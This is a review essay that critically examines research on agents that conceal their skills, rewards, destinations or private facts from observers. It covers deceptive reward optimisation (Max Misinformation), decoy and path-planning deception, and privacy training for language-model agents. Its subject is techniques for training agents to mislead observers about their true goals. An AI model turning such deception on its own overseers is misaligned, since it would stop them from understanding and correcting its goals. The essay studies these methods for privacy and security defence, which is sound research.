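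A rival with complete recordings can avoid the memory problem by sorting them first. On the ring road, it can discard every anticlockwise run and train a memoryless clone on the rest. The clone then takes ten steps, and the rival loses only half of its recordings. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) presents a related method that weights each demonstration and excludes those that look adversarial. The method is designed for training data that contains bad demonstrations, and it might not separate experts that all perform well. A copier who suspects a mixture could instead group similar runs and clone one group.

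Cloning methods have also changed since 2020. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes clones that predict a chunk of several actions at once, and training objectives that preserve different valid behaviours instead of averaging them. On the ring road, a clone that copies chunks of m moves and picks a new chunk at random each time needs 100/m steps, if m divides ten:

| Moves per chunk | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
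|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to the customer | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

This clone has no memory between chunks, but it matches the experts when each chunk contains ten moves. A memoryless clone that chooses one action at a time is therefore a weak observer by current standards, and a defence that works only against such a clone offers little protection.

### Follow-up work

No replication or extension of APE appears to have been published by October 2026, so the evidence for it still comes from one small grid world. Piazza and Behzadan proposed CRoP a year after APE but did not compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether a mixture of experts protects a skill better than randomised actions for the same loss in the owner's task performance.

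The most similar defence is EDM, which protects image classifiers. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) explains that EDM uses an ensemble of diverse models that give dissimilar answers to inputs unlike the normal ones, because a copier is likely to send such inputs. This would not stop a rival who only watches, and neither would the random answers to invalid inputs that Zhuang and colleagues tested. The same paper cites theoretical work by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who argue that model extraction is "inevitable" even against randomised defences, because any reasonably accurate model leaks information through its answers.

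## Misleading an observer about the reward or the goal

Mixing policies protects a skill. An owner who wants to protect a purpose has two options, which the military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley named dissimulation and simulation. Dissimulation hides the truth, while simulation (unrelated to computer simulation) suggests something false. Suppose one of the delivery robot's customers is a jeweller, and a thief watches the robot to find out which customer matters most. The robot might visit all its customers about equally often, which is dissimulation, or make frequent trips to an empty warehouse, which is simulation.

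Maximum-entropy randomisation is a form of dissimulation, which tries to hide the reward, but it reveals how policies rank under that reward. Chirra and colleagues therefore used simulation, which misleads the observer about the reward, in their 2024 algorithm Max Misinformation.

### The Max Misinformation algorithm

The algorithm gives the agent a second reward, the anti-reward r⁻, which is high for behaviour unlike the best behaviour. It then looks for the policy that maximises

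expected anti-reward, subject to expected return ≥ E_min,

where E_min is the minimum return the owner will accept. As with maximum-entropy randomisation, the constraint can be turned into a weight. The agent maximises λr + r⁻, where r is the true reward and λ is called the dual weight. When λ is zero the agent pursues only the anti-reward, and when λ is very large it behaves almost honestly.

To find the right λ, the program picks a value, trains a policy and measures its true return. It then raises λ if the return is below the minimum and lowers λ if the return is above it. In tasks with few states, a binary search finds λ faster.

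Suppose the delivery robot chooses among three rounds:

| Round | True return | Anti-reward | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 5 | 10 | **30** |
| B | 80 | 5 | 9 | **13** | 29 |
| C | 20 | 10 | **11** | 12 | 16 |

As λ rises, the robot switches from C to B and then to A. If the owner's minimum is 75, round B satisfies it and gives up 20 points. If the minimum is 90, only the honest round A qualifies by itself. The robot can then deceive only by mixing rounds, for example by choosing A and B equally often, which averages 90. Chirra and colleagues describe the policies their algorithm produces as deterministic, which rules out such a mixture, so an owner with a high minimum would get no deception in this example. Larger tasks offer many more policies, so the gaps between their returns are usually smaller.

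### Two ways to build the anti-reward

One method uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. It compares the occupancy of the optimal policy with that of a random policy, and gives a high anti-reward to actions that are common under the random policy but rare under the optimal one. It then trains a new policy on this anti-reward and repeats the comparison with the new policy in place of the random one. After several rounds, the anti-reward favours states that the optimal policy avoids.

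This method needs a measure of distance between two occupancies, and Chirra and colleagues tried eight. In randomly generated tasks, the average correlation between the observer's inferred reward and the true one ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the measure. A different measure was best in each of the three tasks where they compared all eight, and they declined to recommend one. An owner would have to test several against a simulated observer, and the best result would probably overstate the protection against a real observer.

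The other way uses whole trajectories. It sets the anti-reward of an action to −log π*(a|s), where π* is a nearly optimal policy with a little randomness, so actions that π* rarely takes earn the highest anti-reward. Chirra and colleagues give an example with three final states worth 1, 2 and 3. The policy π* reaches them with probabilities of about 0.01, 0.12 and 0.87, and the corresponding anti-rewards are 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15.

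These anti-rewards equal 6.15 minus twice the true reward. That is no coincidence. If π* is a maximum-entropy policy that gives the reward a weight of λ₀, then

−log π*(a|s) = −λ₀ r(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where V is the value of a state, including the entropy bonus. The terms in V are potential shaping, which does not change how policies rank. What remains is the true reward with its sign reversed. As long as the discount factor is the same throughout, maximising this anti-reward means earning as little as the minimum allows.

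Different policies can satisfy this instruction equally well. With a minimum of 2 in the example, the agent could always go to the middle state, or it could go to the best and worst states equally often. Both policies have an average return of 2 and an average anti-reward of 2.15, so they are tied on the objective. However, an observer of the first would conclude that the middle state is the most valuable, while an observer of the second would see the agent go to the best state in half of the runs. The amount of privacy may therefore depend on how the program breaks ties.

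### How well it hid the reward

Chirra and colleagues tested the algorithm in four kinds of task. The random tasks had 28 to 40 states. In Four Rooms, each cell of a room had a value close to that room's average. Frozen Lake limited the deception, because an agent that fell into a hole stayed there and lost a point at every step, which ruled out very bad detours. Cyber Security used ten simulated networks with 25 configurations each.

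One observer used maximum causal entropy IRL and had exact data on how often the agent took each action in each state. The other used IQ-Learn, a related method that works well with little data, and had only ten demonstrations. In the ten-demonstration test, which covered every task except Four Rooms, Max Misinformation protected the reward much better than maximum-entropy randomisation. Policies trained on the rewards IQ-Learn inferred earned clearly less than the optimum under Max Misinformation, but nearly the optimum under maximum-entropy randomisation.

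The protection weakened as the owner's minimum return rose. Chirra and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets the owner trade return for privacy predictably, which was impossible with functional noise. But an owner who can't give up much return gets little privacy. The algorithm also doesn't protect a skill, since an accurate clone still earns at least the minimum.

The comparison with functional noise gave the first observer exact action frequencies. The table lists the average Pearson correlation between the inferred and true rewards, so lower values mean better protection:

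| Task | Functional noise | Max Misinformation, trajectory-based | Max Misinformation, occupancy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

Chirra and colleagues conclude that the trajectory-based version outperforms the noise, but in the random tasks both had an average EPIC distance of 0.58. The differences of 0.06 in the other tasks are small for averages over five instances without confidence intervals. The occupancy-based version did worse than the noise in all three.

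The more serious problem is that the comparison omits the returns of both kinds of agent. With equal correlations, Max Misinformation would be clearly better if the deceptive agent earned 80% of the best return and the noisy agent earned 40%, but adding noise would be better if those returns were reversed.

Chirra and colleagues report a second set of averages in their comparison of Max Misinformation with maximum-entropy randomisation. In this set, the trajectory-based version has an average correlation of 0.58 in the random tasks, compared with 0.30 in the first set, and 0.17 in Frozen Lake, compared with 0.05, although the observer and grid size are the same. Averaging over a different range of minimum returns could explain the change, but the paper does not give the ranges. The change in the random tasks is much larger than any difference between the trajectory-based version and the noise.

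The advantage over maximum-entropy randomisation was large enough to remain clear despite this uncertainty in most tasks. In Four Rooms, for example, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.05. The exception was Cyber Security, where it rose from 0.09 to 0.22 with the trajectory-based version and to 0.46 with the occupancy-based one.

### Observers who expect deception

The two deception-aware observers each inferred a reward from one cluster of visited places, and both did worse than ordinary IRL. The one that picked the most-visited cluster was tested only on Four Rooms and Frozen Lake, while the one that picked a cluster at random was tested only on the random tasks and Cyber Security. Because the two were never tested on the same task, the results don't show which rule was better.

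Both observers also had to give a single answer. Suppose a thief sees that the robot often visits the jeweller and the empty warehouse, and knows that one of them is a decoy. A thief who picks one at random is wrong half the time, but a thief who can break into both doesn't need to know which is the decoy. A fairer test would let the observer list a few candidates and count how often the correct answer is among them.

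A more capable observer could also work backwards from the algorithm. For each plausible reward, it could compute what Max Misinformation would make the agent do, then keep the rewards whose predicted behaviour matches the recordings. Pan and colleagues used a similar search to find floor plans. Many rewards might fit, especially if the observer does not know the owner's minimum, but any knowledge of the task would narrow the list. Until someone tries such an attack, the tests show only that Max Misinformation resists observers who take the behaviour at face value or use a crude correction.

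A deterministic policy also lets an observer easily predict the agent's next action. Chirra and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains several deceptive policies with different anti-rewards and picks one for each episode. Since every policy meets the minimum return, the mixture does too, but training five policies takes about five times as much computation. The other picks actions at random, with a preference for those with high Q-values. It needs only one policy, but the return can fall slightly below the minimum. With either remedy, the reward stayed about as well hidden as before.

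### Decoys in a computer network

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) presents three kinds of deception, each of which adds its own term to the agent's objective. The parameter β controls the strength of the deception, and x is the agent's occupancy measure.

- Diversionary deception leads the observer to any false conclusion. It adds β Σ(x − x*)², a bonus for differing from the optimal occupancy x*.
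- Targeted deception leads to one particular false conclusion. It subtracts β Σ(x − x_target)², a penalty for differing from an occupancy that suggests the chosen decoy.
- Equivocal deception makes a decoy look as important as the real goal. It subtracts β times the squared difference between visits to the real goals and visits to the decoys.

The paper proves a limit on the owner's loss for each kind of deception. In diversionary deception, the optimal policy earns no bonus, so a deceptive policy can beat it only if its bonus is at least as large as the reward it gives up. This means the loss cannot exceed the bonus. The bonus is also limited, because the entries of an occupancy measure always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The limit on the loss therefore grows in proportion to β.

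The experiments used five simulated machines on a network, some real and some decoys. Each machine could be normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and it could wait, defend itself or reset. The observer received 500 trajectories of 500 steps each, inferred a reward and picked the machine that seemed most important. The table gives the results for one real machine and four decoys, with an observer that used a neural network for IRL. For each kind of deception, it lists the weakest setting at which the paper considers the observer deceived:

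| Deception | Reward kept | Runs in which the observer picked the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99 or 100 of 100 |
| Diversionary, β = 0.4 | 98.04% | 0 of 100 |
| Targeted, β = 0.02 | 99.95% | 0 of 100 |
| Equivocal, β = 50 | 99.99% | 36 of 100 |

With targeted deception, the observer picked the intended decoy in all 100 runs. With equivocal deception, it should have picked the real machine and the decoy equally often, but it picked the decoy in 64 runs.

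The losses are so low partly because the decoys contribute little to the score. The experimenters set each decoy's rewards and costs at 1% of those of a real machine. If the machines' rewards are added together, the real one can earn 10 points per step and the four decoys 0.4 in total. The decoys can therefore behave strangely with little effect on the score, and much of the deception can come from them while the real machine works almost normally. The score also leaves out the cost of buying and running four machines that do nothing useful. An owner with only one robot has no such decoys, so the figure of 98% or more may not apply.

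Stronger diversionary deception did not always mislead the observer more. As β rose, the number of runs in which the observer was correct fell from 100 at 0.3 to none at 0.4, then rose to 42 at 0.9 and fell to 22 at 1.0. Guessing would be correct in 20 runs, so at β = 0.9 the owner was still leaking information despite using a much stronger setting than necessary. A test at only one or two settings could easily have missed this rise.

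The theoretical limit is too cautious to help much in choosing β. With two real machines and three decoys, an owner who wants a guarantee of at least 80% of the optimal reward must keep β below about 0.24. At β = 0.2, the observer picked a real machine in 33 runs out of 100, compared with the 40 expected from guessing. At β = 0.4, the observer never picked one, and the owner kept 99.07% of the reward, although the limit allows a loss of about 33%.

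Even if an observer never picks the real machine, its wrong picks can help identify that machine to anyone who knows how the defence works. In the 100 runs at β = 0.4 with one real machine, the observer picked the four decoys 34, 21, 20 and 25 times. A more sophisticated observer could repeat the inference and cross out each machine picked. If the runs are independent, it would cross out all four decoys after about nine runs on average, leaving only the real machine. Targeted deception withstands this method better because the observer picks the same decoy every time and can cross out only one machine. The study does not test observers who expect deception, leaving them for future work.

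### Hiding a destination during one trip

IRL observers usually see many complete runs, but a robber who wants to intercept a cash van sees only part of one trip and must guess the destination before the van arrives. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of observer, who knows the possible destinations but not which one is real. The paper's two methods both use dissimulation and need a trained set of Q-values for every possible destination.

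The ambiguity model keeps several destinations plausible for as long as it can. For each destination, it adds up the differences between the Q-values of the best actions and those of the actions taken so far. If the total is w, the destination's probability is proportional to exp(−w). Suppose the robot's totals are 1 for the hospital, 1 for the factory and 3 for the school. If all three were equally likely at the start, their probabilities are now 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Among the actions that still bring the robot closer to its real destination, the model chooses the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It ignores destinations that no longer make sense, because trying to keep them plausible made the agent zigzag.

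The irrationality model instead favours moves that make little sense for reaching any destination. A weight α between 0 and 1 balances this preference against progress towards the real destination, and at α = 0 the agent is honest.

Liu and colleagues tested both on 40 path-planning layouts and ten Pac-Man maps. Their observer was an algorithm that assumed the agent was honest. At each checkpoint, they subtracted the probability it gave the real destination from the probability it gave the most likely false one, then averaged the differences. A positive score means the observer, on average, gave a false destination a higher probability than the real one.

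| Agent | Average score | Length of route |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | Shortest |
| Ambiguity model | −0.16 | Shortest of the deceptive agents |
| Irrationality model, α = 0.3 | −0.13 | Longer |
| Irrationality model, stronger setting | −0.009 | Sometimes over four times the honest route |

All the scores are negative, so on average the observer still considered the real destination more likely than any false one. At the strongest setting, the observer considered a false destination almost as likely as the real one, but some routes were so long that few owners would accept them. The ambiguity model improved the score by only 0.08, about half the standard deviation across maps.

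The reward scale makes it easy to overlook how much deception can lengthen the agent's route. The agent received 10,000 points for arriving and lost one point for each ordinary step. Without discounting, an honest route of 60 steps would earn 9,940 points and a route of 240 steps would earn 9,760, only 1.8% less for a trip four times as long. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting path lengths. They also note that an honest agent may be preferable where deception has a low priority.

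They also tested the path-planning agents on 69 people recruited online. The participants knew that the agent might be hiding its destination, a possibility the algorithm did not account for. Each saw 38 partial routes, showing the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a trip, and estimated how likely each destination was. After a quarter of the route, their accuracy was close to chance. At 75%, the deceptive agents still led them to favour a false destination on average, whereas the algorithm by then favoured the real one.

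People seem to have been easier to deceive than the algorithm, even though they expected deception. But they were less accurate than the algorithm when the agent was honest, and early in the trip they often suspected honest agents of deceiving them. Every participant was warned to expect deception, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from people's difficulty in judging the shortest route. With three destinations and 75% of the route visible, participants were more accurate about the ambiguity model than about the honest agent, but the difference was less than 3%, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of it to noise. There were 480 partial routes, so each received only five or six judgements on average. Participants were paid four dollars for the whole task, far less than a robber would have at stake.

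### An observer who learns from each trip

Chirra and colleagues object that deception planned for a single trip fails when the observer sees many trips. If the robot always goes to the same place, one complete recording reveals the destination. If the destination changes, the observer can still learn from complete recordings which early detours tend to lead to which destinations.

*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly this happens. In each of 100 runs, the agent made 400 trips on grid maps with five possible destinations. The observer was a recurrent neural network already trained on shortest routes. On each trip it saw the first 40% to 60% of the path and gave a probability for every destination. After the trip it received the full path and the true destination, and updated once.

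The ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues misled the observer well at first, because its detours differed from the shortest routes the observer had trained on. But its routes hardly changed, so the observer gradually learned to recognise them. A 2023 successor to the model also became less deceptive over the 400 trips. The 2021 results therefore hold only for observers who do not learn.

Cao and colleagues propose an agent, called Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), that keeps changing its routes. After each trip, it learns what probability the observer gave to the real destination, and it receives a smaller reward for arriving if that probability was high. It also receives a penalty when the observer's probabilities are far from equal. The agent updates its policy after every trip. After every second trip, it also adjusts the starting point for these updates so that it can adapt faster next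 time.

Throughout the 400 trips, the observer assigned a lower probability to the real destination with DeMP than with any other agent. DeMP's routes were slightly longer than the others'. A similar agent that updated only after each trip gradually lost its advantage, so DeMP's additional updates seem to matter.

It is less clear why this matters. Cao and colleagues argue that DeMP anticipates how the observer will learn, and they derive a mathematical term for this. But their algorithm's update rule omits that term and follows only the effect of the agent's own earlier updates. In their experiments, they also left out the second derivatives to save computation. The benefit may simply come from a second, slower adjustment that keeps the agent's routes varied.

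In a further test of the harm the remaining leakage could do, simulated pirates headed for whichever destination the observer thought most likely and tried to catch the agent on the way. As the observer gained experience, the pirates caught every kind of agent more often. DeMP had the lowest capture rate and the slowest increase, but it did not stop the observer from improving.

Two features of the experiment favour the agent. After each trip, the agent receives the observer's exact probabilities, which a real thief would be unlikely to share with the robot's owner. The owner could train a stand-in observer instead, but the agent would then adapt to the stand-in, whose mistakes might differ from the real observer's. The observer also updates only once after each trip, using only that trip's data. An observer that stored all 400 routes and trained on them repeatedly would probably learn faster.

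It is also unclear how much the observer could have learned without watching the routes. Cao and colleagues write in one place that the destination changes at random with each trip, and in another that they choose a starting point and destination once, at the beginning of the experiment. If the destination changes, an observer who ignores the path is right 20% of the time. If it stays the same, such an observer could remember where the last trip ended and be right every time from the second trip on. In that case, DeMP's low scores would reflect a weak observer more than effective deception.

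## Hiding private facts that an agent's actions reveal

One of the delivery robot's customers is recovering from an operation and does not want the neighbours to know. The robot does not need this fact to deliver the parcel, so it can treat every customer alike and hide the operation without lowering its return. A skill is harder to hide because a clone copies the same actions that earn the return.

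Unlike a clone, an observer who wants a private fact doesn't have to perform the task, so small errors don't compound. One revealing action may be enough. If the robot uses a different greeting for ill customers, a neighbour needs to hear it only once to learn that a customer is ill, even if the robot is discreet the rest of the time.

### How much a task has to reveal

Some private facts do affect the work. *Indistinguishable Agents* separates what the task forces an agent to reveal from what it reveals needlessly. Let S be the private fact, C the facts that the task needs, and V what the observer sees. If V reveals C, then

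I(S; V) = I(S; C) + I(S; V | C),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. No agent that does the task can avoid the first term. The second is whatever the observer learns beyond that.

Suppose half of the robot's customers are ill, and that 80% of ill customers and 20% of the others order refrigerated parcels, which come in a recognisable box. A neighbour who uses the box to guess whether a customer is ill is right 80% of the time, and the box reveals 0.28 bits about the customer's health. The robot cannot reveal less if the parcels have to stay cold. The special greeting belongs to the second term, and the owner can remove the greeting without affecting deliveries.

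An agent can therefore hide a fact with little loss of task performance when the task does not depend on that fact. Four studies from 2026 differ in how much their tasks depend on the hidden fact.

### The twin-world game

The game in *Indistinguishable Agents* uses pairs of worlds with the same task but different private facts. In one pair, a user asks a shopping agent for cheap gardening gloves and mentions a collapsed pension fund and a daughter's opioid addiction. In the twin world the request is identical, but the user has started a small business and suffers from migraines. The game has three steps:

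1. A coin toss selects one of the two worlds.
2. The agent does the task in that world.
3. The observer receives everything that reaches it during the task, along with both sets of private facts, and guesses the world.

If the observer is right with probability p, its distinguishing advantage is |2p − 1|. The best possible observer picks the world in which the agent was more likely to produce what it saw. Its advantage equals the total variation distance,

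TV = ½ Σ |p₀(v) − p₁(v)|,

where p₀(v) and p₁(v) are the probabilities of the view v in the two worlds.

Suppose the agent tells the shop that money is tight in 60% of runs when the pension has collapsed and in 10% of runs in the twin world. The distance is 0.5, and an observer who bases each guess on whether the agent makes that remark is right 75% of the time. An observer who ignores the remark has an advantage of zero, although the agent leaks just as much. Apart from sampling error, the measured advantage is therefore a lower bound on the leakage.

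The bound can be loose. Against the same undefended shopping agent, the language models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B had advantages of 53.9% and 80.9%, while a much smaller model trained on records of the agent's behaviour reached 86.3%. A study that used only gpt-oss-120b as the observer would have badly underestimated the leakage.

The paper's defence, Twin-World Indistinguishability training (TWAIN), uses a frozen copy of the original agent as a practice observer. This copy estimates ℓ, the logarithm of how much more likely the view is in the true world than in the twin. The agent's reward in the shopping tests is

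success − 0.5 × ℓ, with ℓ limited to between 0 and 3.

In the glove task, the untrained agent told the store's assistant that the customer was retired and had financial difficulties. Here ℓ was 3.37, meaning the view was about 29 times as likely in the true world. The penalty reaches its maximum of 1.5, which is more than the one point for a successful purchase, so the agent would score higher if it failed the task but revealed little than if it succeeded and revealed this much.

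A second model, judging whether the agent had disclosed any private detail, put the probability of a leak in this run at 0.2%. The agent had turned the details into general phrases, which the judge missed. The same problem affected another agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. An instruction to protect privacy cut the share of its runs with a detected disclosure from 50.8% to 9.4%, but an observer still had an advantage of 46.9%.

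*Indistinguishable Agents* also proves that the penalty limits what any observer can learn about the private facts, but the proof needs exact values of ℓ. In practice a language model estimates these values, so the evidence of privacy comes from the tests.

### Shopping without the life story

In the shopping tests, the store's assistant asks about the customer's health, family, work or money. The harder version also makes silence costly, because the assistant recommends a suitable product only after the agent has named at least half of the requirements. The table gives results for 128 test tasks, with Qwen3-32B as the observer:

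| Agent | Tasks completed | Observer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.6% | 80.9% |
| Trained for the task only | 87.7% | 91.0% |
| Trained with TWAIN | 83.8% | 3.1% |
| Untrained, with its input cut to what the task needs | 35.2% | 1.2% |

TWAIN improved both measures compared with the untrained agent. However, most of the gain in completed tasks comes from practice at shopping, so the right control is the agent trained only for the task. That agent failed 12.3% of tasks, while the agent trained with TWAIN failed 16.2%. The experimenters trained each agent only once, so chance could account for some of this difference.

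The agent could hide private facts with little loss of task performance, mainly because the task was designed so that those facts have nothing to do with the products, which makes the unavoidable leakage close to zero. Simpler methods also worked. Replacing the carefully written twin with a random shopper's profile gave an advantage of 0.8%, and the agent completed 85.4% of its tasks. Penalising detected disclosures left an advantage of 50.8% after the usual 60 training steps, but after 120 steps the advantage fell to 2.3%, with 95.1% of tasks completed. TWAIN at 120 steps had an advantage of 6.2% and completed 88.3% of tasks.

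A weak observer is a less likely explanation, because the small model that reached 86.3% against the undefended agent reached only 0.2% against TWAIN, even after training on TWAIN's records. Combining eight sessions raised an observer's advantage from 4.5% to 9.4%. But the store's assistant asked only one scripted question about the customer, and a real assistant could ask for more.

Protecting privacy reduced task performance more when the agent had to write messages, which were often about the private fact. Compared with task-only training, TWAIN reduced the advantage from 54.9% to 19.4%, and helpfulness fell from 2.77 to 2.60 on a scale of 0 to 3. A heavier privacy penalty lowered helpfulness to 2.37 but left the advantage at about 20%. Some of the remaining leakage may be unavoidable in a useful message.

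### Research queries that add up

A research agent may need private material to decide what to look up. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,001 tasks, most of which combine a company's internal documents with the public web. In one example, the agent must find how much a retailer's online traffic grew in 2020. The answer, 15%, is in an internal document, and the agent needs it for the next question, which is about a public source that contains the same figure.

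The observer sees only the web queries, in order. The early ones mention the retailer by name and refer to its traffic, and a later one contains the figure 15%. Each query looks harmless, but together they suggest that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%. This is called the mosaic effect.

Gurung and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways. One rewarded only good research, while the other also applied a penalty based on a classifier that estimates the probability that a set of queries leaks private information. A new batch of queries is penalised if its own probability is above 0.5, or if it raises the probability for the recent queries as a whole above that level. For example, if the earlier queries have a probability of 0.4 and adding the new batch raises it to 0.8, the penalty is at least 0.3, even if the new batch would be harmless by itself.

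| Agent | Tasks solved | Runs that leaked | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Task-only training increased leakage, partly because the agent sent more queries. Joint training reduced leakage and raised task success compared with the untrained agent, and its task success was only 1.2 points lower than that of task-only training.

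The jointly trained agent mostly left out details that the search engine didn't need. For example, a query about a public report may need the figure 15% but not the retailer's name. The agent named the company in 16.8% of its queries, compared with 42.9% for the untrained agent, and the share of queries containing a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

A simple filter also worked well, which suggests that much of the leakage was incidental. It removed the company's name, and any other names the agent had seen in the internal documents, from the untrained agent's web queries. Leakage fell from 34.0% to 11.6%, and the agent still solved 48.8% of its tasks. With the same filter, the jointly trained agent leaked in 2.0% of runs and solved 57.5% of its tasks. A stricter filter that removed every name reduced the jointly trained agent's leakage to 1.1%, but also reduced its success rate to 52.6%.

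Leaving out the company's name helps less if the observer already knows whose queries it is reading, as a search provider with a corporate customer might. One test partly covers this case, because it gives the observer questions about the internal documents, and these questions usually name the company. The observer answered at least one question fully correctly in 3.5% of runs with joint training and 28.5% with task-only training.

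The choice of observer made a larger difference. The model that judged leakage in the main results had also labelled the classifier's training data. When Gurung and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as the observer instead, on 100 of the test tasks, the jointly trained agent leaked in 14.3% of runs and the untrained agent in 52.0%, so the improvement remained large.

These figures cover only facts from the internal documents, not whether the observer could tell what the agent was trying to find out. Opus 4.7 could tell in 75.7% of the jointly trained agent's runs, so a company quietly investigating a takeover would get little protection.

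Joint training did not reduce leakage for every model. Gemma-3-4B's leakage rose from 0.7% to 3.7%, while its success rate rose from 7.4% to 18.9%. The untrained version made only 0.3 web queries per task, so it had few chances to leak.

The method also protects only the channel its penalty covers. *Indistinguishable Agents* tried a version of it on the shopping agent that based the penalty on search queries and used an untrained model in place of the classifier. The observer's advantage was 86.3%, because the agent's messages to the store's assistant revealed private facts.

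### A budget in a negotiation

A buyer's budget is harder to hide, because it limits what the buyer can offer. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations in which an agent raises its offer over up to three rounds. Without a defence, the offer in round t is

o_t = o₁ + (θ − o₁)(t/T)^α,

where o₁ sets the starting point, θ is the secret budget, T is the number of rounds and α controls how quickly the agent concedes. An observer who knows T and α can work out the budget from two offers. The defence adds random noise, which shrinks from round to round, and then lowers any offer that exceeds the budget.

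Three machine-learning models estimated the budget, which could range from 0 to 1. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true value. Always guessing 0.5 would be correct about 10% of the time.

| Observer | Correct without defence | Correct with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Boosted decision trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |

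The reported reduction of 43% to 50% is in percentage points. The defence removed 59% to 69% of what these observers gained over the 10% baseline by watching.

Rani reports that the defence slightly improved utility, with "Nash surplus" rising from 0.890 to 0.908. The term usually means the gains from a deal, but here it means the agreed price divided by the agent's budget, so a higher score is worse for a buyer. With a budget of $3,000, the average price would rise from $2,670 to $2,724, and the buyer would save $276 instead of $330, or 16% less.

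The price divides the joint surplus between buyer and seller without changing its total, but the total falls when a worthwhile deal fails. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from 97.0% to 90.4%, so failures more than tripled. Negotiations also took 1.43 times as long. The price ratio cannot reflect the failed deals, because if it counted them as zero, the average completed deal would have cost more than the buyer's budget, which the agent never exceeds.

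The choice of noise level is also puzzling. Rani describes picking the level that gave the most privacy without reducing the surplus below that of the undefended agent, and settles on 0.25. The results for other levels do not fit that rule:

| Maximum noise | Deals completed | Price divided by budget | Budget inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.2% | 0.889 | 68.5% |
| 0.10 | 91.2% | 0.900 | 56.5% |
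| 0.25 | 91.8% | 0.908 | 41.5% |
| 0.50 | 90.5% | 0.932 | 30.0% |
| 1.00 | 90.5% | 0.954 | 26.5% |

A level of 1.00 is better than 0.25 by the stated rule. The deal completion rate is 1.3 percentage points lower at 1.00, but two sets of runs at 0.25 differed by about as much (90.4% and 91.8%). However, a buyer's average saving at 1.00 falls to 4.6% of the budget, compared with 11.0% without the defence. A level of 0.25 may therefore be a sensible compromise for a buyer, although the stated rule doesn't support it.

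The observers were also weak. All three had trained on undefended negotiations. Rani added a neural network that adapted to the defence, and it was right 34.1% of the time, only 1.6 points more than the ordinary network. It was still less accurate than the random forest, which was right 40.2% of the time without adapting.

Judging from the formulas, a much simpler attack is to take the agent's third offer as its budget. In the third round the intended offer equals the budget, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Half the time the noise is positive, and the agent then offers exactly its budget. Another 34% of the time the offer falls short by less than 0.05. If the noise is on the same scale as the accuracy test, this guess will be right about 84% of the time. The attack works only when a negotiation reaches the third round, as the failed ones presumably do.

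The formal guarantee of differential privacy does not rule out such an attack. Its proof assumes that the agent caps its offers at a public ceiling, but in the experiments the agent capped them at its secret budget. Even with a public ceiling, the paper's formula gives an ε above 28, which would allow two budgets to produce the same offers with probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a trillion.

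The agent needs its budget to negotiate, so the small reported loss in task performance is due more to the choice of metric and the weak observers than to the task.

### Appliances behind a smart meter

A smart meter records a household's total electricity use every few seconds or minutes, and software can often work out from this total which appliances are on. In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, Zhang and Mustafa (2026) used a home battery to disguise the readings. Their agent replays any of ten recorded appliance patterns. Charging the battery in the pattern of a kettle makes it look as if a kettle is on, while discharging it in that pattern can hide a real one. The household uses its appliances as usual, so the cost is in the battery and the electricity bill.

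The agent does not know which software an attacker will use, so it trains against a stand-in. This is a neural network that has learned to reconstruct ordinary household readings, and the agent earns a reward for increasing its error. Zhang and Mustafa then tested the agent against six attackers that it had not trained against, on one day of data from a British house and one from an American house:

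| | UK-DALE (British) | REDD (American) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of attacker and appliance | 24 | 30 |
| Increase in error when estimating power | 107% | 166% |
| Fall in F1, a score for detecting when an appliance is on | 79% | 80% |
| Pairs with a significant increase in power error | 22 | 22 |

The defence clearly worked on attackers it wasn't trained against, but the 166% increase in error depends heavily on one appliance. The errors are summed over all 30 pairs, so appliances that use a lot of power count most. In the detailed results, the six microwave pairs account for 58% of the increase, and without them the increase would be 94%. The agent's patterns include microwaves, so the attackers probably made many false microwave detections.

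Power error can also be a misleading measure of privacy. In six of the American pairs, all for lights or sockets, the attacker's error fell when the defence was on. In one attacker's results for the lights, the error fell from 96 to 45 even though the F1 score fell from 0.30 to 0.07. An attacker that hardly ever reports the lights as on can have a smaller error than one that reports them as on at the wrong times.

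The household saved money while protecting its privacy, because its battery charged when electricity was cheap and discharged when it was expensive. Over the day, electricity cost 1.224 less than without a battery, in an unstated currency, and battery wear cost 0.460, for a net saving of 0.764. A household with a battery could save money this way without hiding anything, so the cost of privacy is the difference between this saving and the most the battery could have saved. Zhang and Mustafa plot this trade-off by varying how much weight the agent gives to cost, but in the main tests the agent ignored cost.

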